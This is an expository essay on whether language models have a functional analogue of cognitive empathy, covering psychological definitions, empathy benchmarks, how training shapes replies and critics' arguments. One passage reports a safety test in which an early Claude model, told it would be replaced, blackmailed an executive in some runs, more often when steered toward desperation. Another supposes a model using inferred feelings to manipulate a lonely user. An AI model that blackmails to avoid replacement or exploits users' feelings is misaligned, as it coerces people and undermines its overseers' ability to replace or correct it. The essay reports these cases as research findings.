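# Cognitive empathy in language models: what text prediction and human feedback produce

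## Empathy and the training of language models

Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person feels and why, without necessarily sharing the feeling. Psychologists developed the idea to describe people, but it is now also discussed in relation to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they answer many messages from people who are upset. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a university textbook, that human raters often judge these answers more empathetic than answers people wrote. A model first learns to predict human text, and then its developers tune it, partly on people's judgements of its replies. Either stage might produce a process that functions as cognitive empathy, one that infers the user's feeling, attributes it to the user and uses it to shape the reply. Alternatively,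 the model may have learned only the phrases that sympathetic people use.

### The kinds of empathy

EmpatheticDialogues is a crowdsourced collection of about 25,000 conversations, each built around one of 32 emotions. One message in it reads, "Hello, yesterday was my birthday and my wife completely forgot!" In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) reprint this message among the inputs they gave to a language model. It is labeled "sad", though it contains no word for a feeling.

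To answer well, a reader has to infer several things that the message doesn't state. The feeling is the writer's, and the wife may not know that anything is wrong. A forgotten birthday hurts mainly because someone close forgot it. The exclamation mark could express hurt, indignation or a rueful joke, so a careful reader allows for each. The reader also has to work out what the writer wants from a reply, which is probably not advice on how to remember birthdays.

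Emotion recognition, such as labeling a message "sad", is the least demanding part of cognitive empathy. Bollepally and colleagues trained a classifier to label short descriptions of situations based only on which words occur in them, without representing who feels what or why. It picked the correct emotion out of ten 54.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though some of the descriptions name the emotion, which makes the task easier.

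Cognitive empathy also involves working out whose feeling it is and why they have it. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an active process by which an observer infers another person's mental state, chiefly by taking that person's point of view. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how well the inference matches what the other person thought and felt, and they measure it by comparing the observer's guess with the person's own report. Sometimes a message contains too little information for anyone to guess well. Another message in the same collection reads, in full, "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday", and its label is "grateful", presumably because somebody stopped to help. Even a reader with excellent cognitive empathy would not infer gratitude from those words,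 and would do better to ask what happened next.

Affective empathy means responding to another person's feeling with a fitting feeling of one's own. Van Duijn and colleagues use a stricter definition from the psychologists de Vignemont and Singer, in which the observer's feeling must match the other person's and arise from observing them, and the observer must be aware that the other person is its source. The textbook's term for a response without that awareness is emotional contagion. For example, when a mouse catches its foot in the undergrowth, its stress tends to spread to a companion, even if the companion doesn't register where the stress came from.

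Either kind of empathy can easily occur without the other. A marriage counsellor at the end of a long day may understand exactly why the birthday hurt and feel nothing. A confidence trickster may understand it just as well and use that knowledge to manipulate the writer. A friend who hears only the writer's flat voice on the telephone may become gloomy without knowing about the birthday.

Compassion is a feeling *for* someone, together with a wish to protect or care for them. Lahnala and colleagues separate it from sympathy, which is sorrow over a person's present trouble, and from tenderness, which is a warm feeling towards someone who seems vulnerable. None of these requires sharing the other person's emotion, so one can feel warm concern for a man who is furious. Compassion also does not guarantee that one understands the other person correctly. The writer's brother may long to help but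 wrongly conclude that a divorce lawyer is needed.

Theory of mind is the attribution of mental states, including beliefs, desires, intentions, knowledge and emotions. Cognitive empathy is, roughly, the part of it that deals with feelings. The classic test of theory of mind involves beliefs but no feelings. Children hear that a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in one cupboard, and that she moves it to another while he is out. They are then asked where he will look for it. In the original experiment by Wimmer and Perner in 1983, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the old cupboard, while 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. In the birthday case, a reader would be making a similar inference by recognising that the wife does not know she forgot, and so will not apologise over breakfast unless somebody tells her. The reader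 could work that out and still have no idea how the writer feels.

### Where the distinction comes from

Davis (1980), in *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, traces the distinction between sharing a feeling and understanding it to Adam Smith. In 1759, Smith separated a quick, involuntary sympathy from an intellectual kind, in which a person recognises another's emotion without feeling it. Twentieth-century researchers mostly studied one or the other, and when their tests covered both, they tended to combine them into one score.

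Davis thought the single scores hid important differences. In the most widely used test for children, the child looked at pictures of another child in various situations and reported his or her own feelings. To get a full score, the child had to recognise the emotion in the picture and react to it. Two children could therefore get the same low score for different reasons, if one misread the emotion and the other recognised it but did not react to it.

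To address this, Davis developed a new questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index. He asked 452 people to rate how well each of more than 50 statements described them, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. He found four groups, and found them again with a revised set of statements and 427 new respondents. The final version has 28 statements in four scales. The perspective taking scale measures cognitive empathy. The other three measure empathic concern, which is warmth and compassion towards people in trouble; personal distress, which is the respondent's own anxiety at seeing people in trouble; and fantasy, which is absorption in fictional characters. "Emotional" is too broad a label because it covers both compassion and personal distress, and one early distress item describes becoming so uncomfortable around a depressed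 friend that it is hard to talk to them.

In *Measuring individual differences in empathy*, Davis (1983) compared the four scales with measures of social functioning, self-esteem, emotionality and sensitivity to others in 1,344 undergraduates. Each scale related to these measures in its own predictable way, which is the main evidence that the scales measure different things. The scales do not measure skill. The *Interpersonal Reactivity Index* page from Eckerd College, Davis's institution, describes perspective taking as a *reported* tendency to adopt other people's points of view, so someone may report doing this constantly and still be wrong about people most of the time.

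### Conflicting usage in machine learning

Researchers who build and study language models borrowed this vocabulary, often without defining it clearly. Lahnala and colleagues classified 48 papers on empathy in language processing by how they defined the word. Eight gave no definition or description, ten left readers to infer one from the task, and ten gave a description that was vague or conflated empathy with related ideas. The most common evaluation method, used in 19 of the papers, was a single rating that covered only emotional empathy.

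Newer papers do define their terms, but differently. Bollepally and colleagues use "cognitive empathy" for representing another's emotional state, which is close to the psychologists' sense, but they use "affective empathy" for generating an appropriate response. A psychologist would call that expressed empathy, meaning empathy shown in the words of a reply, regardless of what produced them. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025), Malik, Karnaze and colleagues nearly reverse the two terms, using "affective empathy" for recognising the user's emotion and "cognitive empathy" for producing a fitting reply. They credit this usage partly to Lahnala's work, and the 2022 review does list emotion recognition among the processes of emotional empathy, which helps explain it. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third kind, "compassionate empathy", which includes being moved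 to help.

These differences in definition can reverse the meaning of a finding. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses the psychologists' definitions, reports that large models outscored people on tests of cognitive empathy but scored lower than people on affective empathy. Under Malik and colleagues' definitions, the same words would mean that the models write better replies than people do but are worse at recognising emotions. Such results can be interpreted safely only by checking what the researchers measured.

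Studies of empathy in language models have often measured EPITOME scores. Sharma, Miner and colleagues devised EPITOME with clinical psychologists for online forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress (*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, 2020). A reply receives three separate scores, each 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The paper's running example is a post saying that the writer is about to have an anxiety attack.

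- **Emotional reactions** are expressions of warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" earns a 1. "I feel really sad for you" earns a 2, because it names the emotion.
- **Interpretations** communicate an understanding of what the person is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- **Explorations** are questions about what the person has not said. "What happened?" is weak, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong, since it picks out a particular feeling to ask about.

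A reply that only gives advice or information scores 0 on all three.

Sharma and colleagues are explicit that they score what a reply expresses, so their interpretation score does not directly measure cognitive empathy, although the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues maps the one onto the other. Their annotation guide treats "That must be terrible" as a strong interpretation, though that sentence would fit under nearly any sad message. A reply telling the birthday writer to bring it up tonight, before it turns into a week of silence, would score nothing, even though it is decent advice and rests on a fair reading of the marriage. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) classes the EPITOME labels as abstractions because a third person reads the text and assigns a grade.

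The human benchmark is also lower than one might expect, so a model that exceeds it is not necessarily remarkable. Eight trained annotators scored 10,143 replies by volunteers on the support network TalkLife and on Reddit. About 71% of the replies contained no interpretation, and only 6% contained a strong emotional reaction.

Later researchers usually replace the annotators with software, and the scores depend heavily on which software they choose. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, scored the same replies from a Llama model twice, once with classifiers trained on the human annotations and once with another language model that followed the same written instructions. The average interpretation score was 0.46 from the classifier and 1.875 from the language model, on a scale with a maximum of 2. This suggests that the absolute level of a score means very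 little, though changes in scores from the same scorer may still be informative.

### How a language model comes to write a reply

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with incoming text. Before training, the parameters are random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes a stretch of human writing and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this on more text. The collections of text often contain trillions of tokens. SmolLM3, an open model, was pretrained on 11.2 trillion.

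Some of those predictions concern feelings. To explain theory of mind, van Duijn and colleagues use an unfinished sentence in which A learns that B has made other plans for the evening of their anniversary dinner. The sentence stops just before saying how A felt. Readers supply "hurt" or "betrayed" without being hurt themselves. Pretraining treats the missing word as a token to predict, just as it would a missing word in a recipe or a tax form.

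A language model turns incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities through a stack of layers. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token, and each layer then revises that list. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small Meta model that Bollepally and colleagues studied, has 28 layers after the initial lookup and holds 3,072 numbers per token at each level. The model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its activations are computed anew for every text. If the model represents this particular writer's hurt over this particular birthday, that representation should therefore be in the activations.

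Attention is the step that lets one token's activations draw on earlier text. At each layer, the model computes weights over the tokens so far, never later ones, and mixes information from them into the current token in proportion to those weights. It does this several times in parallel, with different weights each time. The word "forgot" on its own could be about keys, but by the time the upper layers process it, its activations can include information from "wife" and "birthday" as well. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text that later tokens can draw on.

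Bollepally and colleagues recorded where attention went while their model wrote 200 short replies. Only 5.8% went to the user's message. Most of the rest went to the standing instructions and formatting (44.7%) and to a marker that opens every text (34.8%). Within the message, tokens related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the others. Attention weights show where information could have flowed, so this difference does not prove that the emotion-related tokens changed the reply. The researchers give the same caution and call for experiments that intervene on the model.

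Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue documents. Given the birthday message, it might write a stranger's reply or continue the complaint in the writer's voice, since both follow such messages on the internet. Base models also perform poorly on the question-and-answer format of psychological tests, so researchers can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to alternative endings of a story.

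Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers commonly start by training the model further on example conversations, so that it replies as the assistant instead of continuing the user's message. In feedback tuning, which follows, the model produces two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. One reply to the birthday message might be "Ouch, that must have stung, coming from her. Has she realised yet?" and the other "Many people forget dates. A shared calendar can prevent this." If raters keep preferring replies like the first, training adjusts the model's parameters to make such replies more likely. Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so in the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict the verdicts and use it to score most of the replies.

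The people who rate a chatbot's replies are rarely the people who wrote the messages. Feedback tuning therefore rewards replies that seem fitting to an onlooker, who can approve of a warm reply that misreads the writer's feelings. Pretraining involves neither raters nor a user to comfort. Both stages adjust the same parameters, so a kind answer from the finished chatbot doesn't show which stage made it kind. To find out, researchers have to compare the base model with the tuned model made from it.

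## What a functional analogue of cognitive empathy would have to do

Comparing a base model with its tuned version helps only if researchers know what to look for. They can look for a functional analogue of cognitive empathy, an internal process that does the same job, rather than the brain activity that accompanies it in people.

### Defining a capacity by its job

A functional definition identifies a state by what causes it, what it does and how it combines with other states. Thirst, for example, is caused by a lack of water and makes an animal look for a drink. It also combines with beliefs, so a thirsty hiker will drink from a stream if he thinks it is clean but not if he thinks it is polluted. Any state that worked this way would count as functional thirst, whatever the creature was made of and whether or not it felt anything.

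In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) applies this approach to valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of states such as joy and pain. A functional valenced state is one that plays the causal role of valence, whether or not anyone consciously experiences it. Researchers can therefore study that role without settling whether models are conscious.

Cognitive empathy can be defined in the same way. Evidence about another person's situation, such as the message about the forgotten birthday, triggers it. The observer estimates what the person feels and why, and this estimate, combined with whatever else the observer knows, affects what the observer does next. Two people may both think the writer of the message is hurt, but one who knows that the writer dreads arguments will give different advice from one who knows that the writer wants an apology.

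It is hard to decide how much detail a definition of cognitive empathy should include. Williams discusses this as the specificity problem. Some features of a human state are essential to it, and others are accidents of how humans work. A definition that required a change in heart rate would exclude every machine, while one that required only kind replies to sad messages would include very crude programs. Williams suggests that the right level of detail may depend on why one is asking. If the question is whether a model's replies depend on understanding the user's feelings, the definition should include the steps needed for that understanding but not how human bodies carry them out.

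### Three conditions

The working test below is meant to do that. It is not an established standard, and a researcher with a different purpose could reasonably choose different criteria.

- **Inference:** the model works out what the user feels, and why, from the message and its context.
- **Attribution:** the model assigns that feeling to the user, and not to somebody else in the conversation or to nobody in particular.
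- **Use:** the feeling that the model has assigned to the user shapes its reply.

Each condition has to hold for unfamiliar wordings and situations, because a model's training data includes many descriptions of common ones, such as a forgotten birthday. Researchers can rarely be certain that a message is new to a model, but they can make this likely by combining ordinary details in odd ways. For example, a gardener might write that the judges have disqualified his prize marrow because he reported himself for cheating. The model doesn't have to be right every time, since people aren't either. It matters more whether its accuracy declines gradually as situations become stranger or drops sharply once the stock phrases are gone.

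Good evidence of inference comes from pairs of messages that share most of their words but suggest different feelings. "My wife forgot my birthday, as I had begged her to" suggests relief or amusement, but a model that merely associates "forgot" and "birthday" with sadness would treat it like the original. The opposite test keeps the feeling and changes the words, as in "The table was booked for two, and I ate both starters." If the model succeeded only when the user named the emotion, that would be evidence against inference. So would a confident answer of "grateful" to the message about the car that broke down on the way to work, because the most likely explanation would be that the model had seen the dataset's labels.

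Researchers can test attribution by keeping the emotion the same and changing who feels it. "I'm furious with my sister and she hasn't noticed" and "My sister is furious with me and I hadn't noticed" involve the same emotion and people. The model's activations should distinguish the user's anger from the sister's, and should still attribute the anger to the right person when the conversation later returns to the sister. If the activations show only that anger is present, the model has not met this condition. It would also be a sign of failure if the model consoled a novelist for a character's grief when she had asked it to proofread the chapter in which the character appears.

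To learn whether a model uses a representation of the user's feelings, researchers have to change something and see how the reply changes. For example, they can alter the model's activations while it runs, replacing a representation of the user's hurt with one of relief but leaving the message the same. A model that uses the representation should then reply as if to a relieved person. If the reply only becomes vague or garbled, the intervention has damaged the model without showing that it uses the representation. An unchanged reply is evidence that the model doesn't use it, but not conclusive evidence, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A model can also use the representation without mentioning the feeling, for instance by giving shorter instructions to a frightened user who asks how to stop a leak. Counting sympathetic phrases would therefore miss some cases of use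 and mistake some politeness for use.

### Hard cases

Six cases show what the conditions include and exclude.

| Case | Inference | Attribution | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | No | No | No |
| Lookup table of comforting replies | No | No | No |
| Sentiment classifier with no effect on the reply | In part | No | No |
| Manipulator who does not care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actor performing a script | For the character only | For the character only | For the character only |
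| Counsellor who comforts everyone alike | Possibly | Possibly | No |

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist in its best-known version by searching for keywords and filling in scripted templates. A rule for the word "wife" might produce "Tell me more about your family" regardless of what the user had said about their wife. ELIZA also changed "my" to "your" without representing what the user felt, though the change can look like attributing a feeling to them.

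A lookup table could store a comforting reply to each of many messages. If a perceptive person wrote the replies, a user who kept to the listed messages might find the conversation moving. But the writer made the inferences, and the table has no reply to a message that isn't listed. No one could list every message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible 20-token messages, most of them gibberish, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Unfamiliar messages are therefore a useful test of whether a system makes inferences about the user or only retrieves stored replies.

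A company might use the sentiment classifier to count its unhappy customers. The classifier runs beside the chatbot and records "sad" in a log that the chatbot never receives. It does a small part of the inference, because it labels a message with a feeling without identifying the cause or whose feeling it is. The same could happen inside one model, where researchers might be able to read sadness from the activations even though the later layers don't use that information.

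A manipulator would meet all three conditions, because they test for understanding and not for goodwill. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) observes that psychopathic patients are very good at cognitive empathy but lack the remorse that goes with emotional empathy, and warns that the same could be true of an AI. A model could meet the conditions and use what it had inferred to keep a lonely user talking late into the night.

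An actor who plays a kind doctor may think hard about what the doctor feels and let it shape every line, but the words would be the same if the actor playing the patient had just received terrible news of her own. If the actor instead improvises the part with a real patient and adjusts to that patient's fears, all three conditions hold, even though the kindness is a performance. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, compare the Assistant that users talk to with a character in a novel, with the model as its author (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). A model that plays a character can still meet the conditions if what the character says depends on what the actual user feels.

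If a counsellor says the same soothing things to every client, the replies can't show whether the counsellor reads each client perfectly or stopped reading them years ago. Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used emotion vectors, which are directions in the model's activations associated with particular emotion concepts, and compared the end of the user's message with the point just before the reply. They tested eight messages, ranging from one by a user fired after fifteen years to one by a user delighted that honey never spoils. The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight. Taken alone, that is what we would expect from a counsellor who comforts everyone indiscriminately. Other vectors did vary with the message, and any evidence that the model uses its reading of the user has to come from differences like those.

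Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) object in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* that a chatbot would respond with similar enthusiasm to anyone, so its reply cannot show that the recipient is special. That may be a good reason to value the reply less, but it does not rule out cognitive empathy, because a chatbot can be equally warm to everyone and still address what is troubling each person.

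### The argument from absence of feeling

Some critics would say that no test of this kind can establish empathy, because models do not feel anything. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To empathise with someone is to respond to their feeling with a feeling of one's own.
2. Only something that has feelings can do that.
3. Language models do not have feelings.
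4. Therefore, language models cannot empathise.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The third premise is open to dispute, but the argument's relevance to cognitive empathy depends mainly on the first.

Montemayor and colleagues develop a subtler version of the argument for medicine. They define clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment means to a patient. A doctor who resonates with a patient's changes of mood notices what matters in the story, such as the anxiety in "my headache just kept coming back". They cite evidence that patients tell such doctors more, follow their recommendations more often and cope better with a cancer diagnosis. They argue that an AI has no emotions to guide its attention and can only apply general rules to the case.

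They add that their argument does not rely on qualia, the felt qualities of experience, because the person giving empathy need not have any. They think AI lacks the motivation to help and an agent's attention to another person. This makes their version harder to answer than the simple one, since they would apply it even to a conscious machine that lacked the social and emotional motivation behind human attention.

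The psychologist Anat Perry focuses more on what the recipient gets. She argues that people value empathy partly because it takes the giver time and emotional effort (Perry, 2023, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, quoted in Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*). In her view, an AI puts neither into its reply, so the reply cannot show that the recipient matters. Tagesson and Stenseke answer that a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doubts that it is real, and that people's attitudes to machines can change.

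These critics largely exempt cognitive empathy from their criticism. Montemayor and colleagues write that AI "may be quite good at cognitive empathy". Rubin, Perry and colleagues expect AI to do well at recognising emotional states, which they call the most basic sense of cognitive empathy. Perry took much the same position in a 2026 talk, according to *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), a report in the student newspaper The Justice.

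Their concession points to the standard reply, which is that the first premise defines *affective* empathy. The argument can therefore be sound without ruling out cognitive empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a protocol for a research review, points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so critics who require feeling are holding AI to a stricter standard than the field normally uses.

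A model that inferred feelings correctly only by luck should start to fail on messages unlike any it had encountered. If it kept succeeding, its success would be hard to call accidental, whatever one thought of its agency. That would count against a part of the medical argument that could still threaten cognitive empathy, Montemayor and colleagues' claim that AI lacks the agency to reach its conclusions non-accidentally and so helps people only by luck.

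### Whether understanding feelings requires having them

A better reply for a critic is that humans may manage even cognitive empathy only because they have feelings of their own. Whether this is right depends partly on an old disagreement over how mindreading (also called theory of mind) works.

According to **simulation theory**, people use their own minds as models of other minds. A reader imagines a spouse forgetting the reader's own birthday, notices a sting, and attributes a similar sting to the writer. According to **theory-theory**, people apply general knowledge about how minds work. The reader knows that people mind being forgotten by those close to them, such as a spouse, and concludes that the writer is probably hurt. A simulator needs to be capable of something like the sting, while a theoriser needs only the knowledge and could have learned it from other people's accounts.

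The two methods should also fail in different cases. A simulator who hates birthdays will tend to underestimate the writer's hurt, while a theoriser will struggle with situations that their general knowledge doesn't cover. People may well use both methods.

Several theories of empathy make emotion central. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, surveys some of them while asking whether people can empathise with a chatbot. The primatologist Frans de Waal holds that cognitive empathy would be hard to explain without the motivation that emotion provides. Without it, he writes, people would resemble Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, forever wondering why others feel as they say they do. The philosopher Olivia Bailey holds that empathy yields "humane understanding", in which the empathiser first feels something and then makes sense of the other person's emotion. Currie also suggests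 that something without emotions might be unable to make sense of emotional concepts at all. If so, a model would have trouble even with inference, because without a grasp of hurt it could hardly work out that someone is hurt.

Montemayor and colleagues reject the idea that people infer another's feelings from their own case. They borrow Wittgenstein's point that nobody discovers that they are sad by noticing that their head is hanging. They conclude that resonance guides people, who do not match others' expressions against a list of their own expressions and feelings. They then claim that this kind of matching is the only method open to an AI. That seems wrong for language models. A model can learn how people feel when a spouse forgets them from what many people have written about it, without examining any state of its own. This would be closer to theory-theory, and Currie allows in a footnote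 that GPT might have "something like Theory-Theory" without having a mind.

The rejoinder is plausible for people, but it excludes language models only if nothing can understand feelings without having them. Evidence from humans cannot easily establish that much stronger claim. The psychopathic patients lack remorse but still have other emotions, and might use their own anger or disappointment to simulate other people's, so they aren't a clear counterexample. Similarly, a midwife who has never given birth has still been in pain. Every person tested for cognitive empathy has had some feelings to draw on. If language models have no feelings, they are an unusually direct test of the claim, and we have to study them to find out whether it is true.

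The rejoinder also suggests that a model with only the knowledge people put into text would do worst on feelings that people commonly have but rarely write down.

### "Functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean a model's patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and are partly produced by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience and may work quite differently from human emotions. Functional emotions in this sense are different from cognitive empathy.

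Their clearest example is a test in which the model plays an AI assistant at a company. It learns from the company's emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. When the researchers added the "desperate" vector to its activations, a technique called steering, the rate rose to 72%. When they steered away from desperation, the rate fell to zero. The representation of desperation influenced the model's behaviour roughly as desperation might influence a person's.

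The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the label is too strong. They argue that emotions help people interpret situations and also reorganise how people process them. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, whose emotion representations affect its output like any other feature of the context. However, they cite no measurement of whether these representations narrow the model's attention, which researchers could check in its attention weights.

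Goldenberg and Gross conclude that Claude has learned to represent emotional concepts. This falls short of having emotions, but cognitive empathy does not require having them. Goldenberg and Gross also point out that the same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how each appraises it, for instance as controllable or not. Cognitive empathy therefore takes more than general knowledge about people, such as the link between forgotten birthdays and hurt. The model also has to notice any sign that a particular writer sees the event differently.

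Representing a user's emotion has different causes and effects from having an emotion. A threat to oneself typically causes fear, which leads to self-protection. Evidence that somebody else is in danger causes a representation of *their* fear, which may lead to reassurance, practical help or, from a manipulator, exploitation. A vet can see that a dog is terrified and stay calm. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, which can represent fear while attributing it to a user, a fictional character or a persona. Williams similarly argues that experiments have not adequately separated functional valence from the attribution of valence or from role-play. Both raise the point as a reason to doubt that models have emotions of their own, but attributing an emotion to the user would be evidence of cognitive empathy.

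An active emotion vector alone doesn't show whose emotion it represents. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model uses the same vectors for the emotions of the user, the Assistant and fictional characters, although it also has separate directions for the current speaker and the other one. In one transcript of the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. It was highly active again when the assistant decided to blackmail the executive.

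## Why predicting human text rewards tracking feelings

Pretraining rewards a language model only for predicting text and gives it no direct information about what the writers felt. Pretraining may still favour models that work out people's feelings, because feelings affect what people write.

### The argument from prediction

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people feel affects what they write next.
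2. What they have already written contains evidence of what they feel.
3. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its prediction errors.
4. Therefore, pretraining favours a model that infers people's feelings from earlier text and uses them to predict later text.

Sofroniew and colleagues write that representing emotional states is "likely helpful" for predicting text. Their examples are a frustrated customer, who phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story, who makes different choices from a calm one.

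If the argument is correct, it explains how a model could come to meet the inference condition without anyone intending it. It also gives some support for attribution, since a customer's anger predicts the customer's next message better than it predicts the shop's.

The prediction error in the third premise is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

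Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position *t*, based on all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over every position in the text. A token given a probability of one half adds one bit to the sum, a token given one eighth adds three bits, and a token given a probability of one adds nothing. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which changes the unit but not which model scores better.

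### One word and two moods

Suppose a writer is either calm or upset, with equal chance, and stays that way throughout a conversation. At each turn, a calm writer says "whatever" with probability 0.1 and an upset writer says it with probability 0.5. We only need to predict whether the writer will say it at each turn.

A predictor without mood information should always give "whatever" a probability of 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5. Its average loss is 0.881 bits per word. A predictor given the writer's mood would have an average loss of 0.469 bits per word for calm writers and 1 bit for upset ones, who are harder to predict, or 0.735 bits overall. The difference is 0.147 bits before rounding, which is the most that taking mood into account can reduce the loss.

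A language model has to estimate the writer's mood from earlier words. If the writer has already said "whatever" once, the probability that the writer is upset rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the probability of another "whatever" rises from 0.3 to 0.43. If the writer said something else, they fall to 0.36 and 0.24. Averaged over both cases, using one earlier word saves about 0.025 bits, and each further word brings the saving closer to its maximum.

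| What the predictor uses | Average saving per word (bits) |
|---|---|
| One earlier word | 0.025 |
| Five earlier words | 0.085 |
| Ten earlier words | 0.117 |
| The mood itself | 0.147 |

In real text, tracking feelings usually improves prediction less than this, because few words depend so strongly on mood. Many tokens, such as the second half of a surname, hardly depend on it at all. Learning grammar and common phrases probably reduces the loss much more, so we would expect a model to learn those first. But a small reduction can still matter if it recurs often enough, and a large share of human writing is by or about people who feel something.

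### Word cues without a notion of emotion

A predictor could achieve every improvement in prediction that the table shows from earlier words without representing mood. It would only have to count how often the writer had said "whatever" and look up the best probability for that count. After ten words, for example, it would give "whatever" a probability of 0.10 if the count was zero, 0.17 if it was two and 0.50 if it was five. A perfect reasoner about moods would give exactly the same probabilities.

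The argument has a serious problem. A model gets all its evidence about a writer's mood from the text, so an estimate of the mood only summarises that evidence. Even if both premises about feelings are true and training works perfectly, the result may still be a collection of associations between words.

When there are many cues to a writer's mood, a model needs far fewer associations if it estimates the mood than if it links each cue directly to the words that might follow. People show that they are upset through short answers, swearing, unusual punctuation, an account of a terrible day and hundreds of other signs, and being upset changes hundreds of things they might write next. If there are 1,000 cues and 1,000 affected words, linking each cue to each word takes a million associations. Linking each cue to an estimate of the mood, and the estimate to each word, takes 2,000. The estimate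 also generalises better, because a model that learns a new sign of being upset can immediately apply what it has already learned about how upset people write. Having a limited number of parameters therefore favours something like a general notion of being upset, though a set of narrower notions could still be enough.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a model to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that carries forward a running summary of the text, in this case 4,096 numbers. The training data had no labels for whether a review was favourable, but one of the numbers, since nicknamed the sentiment neuron, came to track this. By applying a single cut-off to that number, the researchers correctly classified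 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Using all 4,096 numbers raised this only to 92.88%.

The model also used this number when it generated text. When Radford and colleagues held it at its positive extreme, the model produced reviews like one that began "Best hammock ever!" At the negative extreme, it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money, although some of these reviews also contained praise. We would expect a model trained to predict reviews to track the reviewer's attitude, because that attitude affects the whole review.

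However, crude methods classified reviews almost as well. An earlier classifier, trained on labeled reviews and using only sequences of up to three words, correctly classified 91.87% of the IMDB reviews. On Yelp reviews, a classifier based on the 500,000 most common sequences of up to five words beat the full model, by 95.64% to 95.22%. Radford and colleagues suggest that their model did worse there because it had learned only about products, while Yelp reviewers write about things like hospitality and atmosphere. Still, short phrases evidently contain most of the evidence about a reviewer's attitude, so high accuracy on ordinary reviews can't show that a model has a general notion of approval.

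Approval of a product is also very different from emotion, since a grieving widower may give an urn five stars. Because a review usually has one writer and one product, a model can predict it fairly well without tracking who feels what.

The same doubt applies to how newer models arrange emotions internally. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, which is also how people tend to rate them. They did not find this surprising, and expected that a simple method of turning words into lists of numbers might produce a similar arrangement from the emotions' names alone. A model could therefore arrange emotion words sensibly without being able to infer the emotion of someone who uses none of them.

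### Modelling the person behind the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes a broader version of the argument. He defines an agent as something that has beliefs and desires, forms intentions based on them and acts accordingly. He claims that language models, when predicting text, sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of its writer and of other people it mentions. He also claims that these representations then affect what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says. These claims closely resemble the conditions of inference and use, but they mostly concern beliefs and goals rather than feelings.

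He illustrates them with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but a model that works out who wrote the beginning of an article can better predict the rest.

Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. A simple probe could identify the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. He then started the network from the average activations for the first type of author, and 89% of the statements it wrote were ones that this type believes. So a network trained only to predict text had inferred a hidden fact about the author, and changing its representation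 of that fact changed what it wrote.

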